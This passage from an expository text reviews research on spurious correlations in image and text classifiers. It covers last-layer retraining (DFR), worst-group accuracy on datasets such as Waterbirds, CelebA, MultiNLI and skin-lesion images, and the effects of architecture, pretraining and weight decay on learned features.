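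Kirichenko and colleagues first ran a simpler test, showing Waterbirds networks the birds on a plain grey background. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could recognize the birds, but misleading backgrounds changed their predictions.

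The network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This fits the consistent shifts that Menon and colleagues observed. If the background adds a roughly fixed amount to the score, using a different threshold for each background can correct for it.

These networks had learned about birds from ImageNet before they saw any biased data, so the test is weak evidence of what a network learns from biased data alone. The Dominoes images allow a stricter test because Kirichenko and colleagues trained their ResNet-20 on them from random weights. They placed one of three kinds of image below the spurious digit: a vehicle, as in the original task; another digit (7 or 9); or a piece of clothing (coat or dress).

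When the upper digit always matched the label, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on all three versions. When it matched in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier fitted to balanced data could decode the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained without the spurious digit. A few exceptions in the training data were enough for the networks to learn good features for the lower half, which was the harder one.

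The results under perfect correlation need a control, because a network trained on one kind of image can produce features that happen to be useful for another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone, then fitted a linear classifier to their features for the complete images. The classifier scored 92.5% on the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the vehicles.

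The network trained on complete images did clearly better than this control only for the 7s and 9s, where it reached about 99%. For clothing and vehicles, its features were about as useful as those of a network that had never seen either. High decoding accuracy on the clothing is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognize coats and dresses. For the vehicles, the core feature was barely decodable, so the problem lies in the features and a new final layer cannot solve it.

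A small network can also encode a core feature that it does not use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a CNN with three convolutional layers (6, 16 and 32 filters) on coloured digits in five classes. Each class contained two digits and had a usual colour.

| Share of images with the usual colour | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
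| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, ordinary training reached 94.5%. At 95% correlation, the small network had therefore lost very little information about the digits, although its own predictions were wrong for most images in the worst group. Despite its small size, it used the colour and still encoded the digit. However, handwritten digits are an easy test. A linear classifier can recognize most of them from the pixels alone, so even mediocre features could preserve most of the information needed to classify them.

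### How architecture and pretraining change the features

Once the last layer has been retrained on balanced data, its accuracy depends mainly on the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses this accuracy to compare methods and models.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, and group DRO with early stopping reached 90.7%. Retraining the last layer of both networks on balanced data changed these to 91.1% and 89.9%. Similarly, on CelebA, retraining raised ordinary training from 44.0% to 89.4% and group DRO from 90.6% to 91.1%. Group DRO had therefore improved the last layer's weights much more than the features beneath it.

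Changing the network made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on FMOW, a set of satellite photographs. The FMOW task is to identify the type of building or land use, and the groups are regions of the world. The models ranged from AlexNet and ResNet-18 to very large vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks. On all three datasets, models with higher average accuracy before retraining tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after it, and CNNs and transformers followed the same trend.

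ConvNeXt networks had the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining, at 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on FMOW. The Waterbirds and CelebA results came from ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much bigger version of ImageNet. On Waterbirds, this network reached 88.9% after ordinary training alone.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, since the largest models also had newer architectures and often more pretraining data. Waterbirds is an especially poor measure of what fine-tuning adds. A linear classifier on features from a ConvNeXt Large never trained on Waterbirds reached 94.0%, and fine-tuning raised this only to 94.3%. Many of the dataset's bird species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned to recognize them.

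MultiNLI is a better test of feature learning because the pretrained features are nearly useless for it at first. It also allows comparisons between two sizes of the same model. DeBERTa is a more recent language model than BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Model | Ordinary training | Retrained, without fine-tuning | Retrained, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 37.4% | 73.8% |
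| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Before fine-tuning, results with BERT's features were only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. After fine-tuning, the larger version of each model scored 2.5 to 3 points higher than the smaller one. Switching from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Base added 8.5 points, so the choice of model mattered more than its size.

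Izmailov and colleagues also varied weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training much as an $L_2$ penalty does. They measured how well a retrained linear classifier could predict the label from BERT-Base's features, and how well another could predict the presence of a negation word, the spurious feature:

| Weight decay | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: label decoded | Worst group: negation decoded |
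|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |

As weight decay rose from 0 to 3, the label became harder to decode and negation became easier. A heavily restricted network thus lost the core feature before the spurious one, as expected if low capacity mainly limits a network's ability to compute difficult features. Retraining the last layer on balanced data could not make up the loss. A BERT-Base trained from random weights showed the same imbalance, with 45.4% for the label and 94.9% for negation.

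Moderate regularization can raise worst-group accuracy without improving the features. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after it. Some weight decay had only made the final layer rely less on gender.

### When retraining is not enough

The balanced examples have to be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training set, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. They attribute this to the network having already trained on those minority examples, so that the features it computes for them no longer resemble those of new examples. When they withheld the minority groups from the first stage of training and used them only for the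 last layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments.

Balancing is also impossible if one of the groups is empty. Izmailov and colleagues studied this problem in ChestX-ray14, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the spurious feature was a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The dataset has no known images of patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. They retrained the last layer of a DenseNet-121 on all the validation images without balancing, and the AUC for the worse group of patients rose only from 0.688 to 0.716. The COVID-19 datasets in which the source determined the label also have empty groups, so DFR would first require positive and negative images from the same hospitals.

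Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which 46% of the benign training images, but none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured patch stuck to the skin. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, they pasted patches into some of the malignant validation and test images.

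| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues highlight the rise in accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%.

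The pasted patches may also have introduced a new shortcut. Before retraining, adding them made no difference to results on the malignant images, although a network that treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have misclassified many of those images. Either the network relied little on patches or it responded differently to pasted and real ones. In the balanced data, every pasted patch was on a malignant lesion and every real one was on a benign lesion. A classifier that could distinguish pasted patches from real ones would therefore do well on both groups with patches, and these are the two groups with the highest accuracy after retraining.

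Retraining the last layer can also keep features that mix useful and spurious signals. On the skin images, it set 96% of the layer's weights to zero. Activation maps, which show where in an image a feature responds, showed that some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches. But some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear classifier cannot separate these two responses within a single feature. It is unclear how common such features are, because Le and colleagues looked at selected examples and warn that activation maps may be inaccurate.

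Retraining the last layer had a limited effect on texture bias too. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the repainted images that Geirhos and colleagues had made. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained on the repainted images from the start had a shape bias of 81.4%, so part of the original network's preference for texture was in its features.

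The most common practical obstacle is that DFR needs group labels. It needs them for a few hundred examples instead of the whole training set, but someone still has to know what the spurious feature is. Kirichenko and colleagues respond that nearly all competing methods use group labels to choose their settings, and that anyone who has such labels should also train on them.

Automatic feature reweighting, a 2023 variant that Hill and colleagues analysed, does not use group labels to fit the last layer. It retrains on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set and gives each example a weight proportional to

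$$\beta_y\,e^{-\gamma\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, $\beta_y$ compensates for unequal class sizes and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\gamma=4$, an example to which the network gave a 5% chance of the correct label counts for about 37 times as much as one with 95%. Many of the examples that the network gets wrong belong to minority groups, so the weights partly restore the balance. Hill and colleagues expect that methods of this kind will do no better than retraining on data balanced with group labels.
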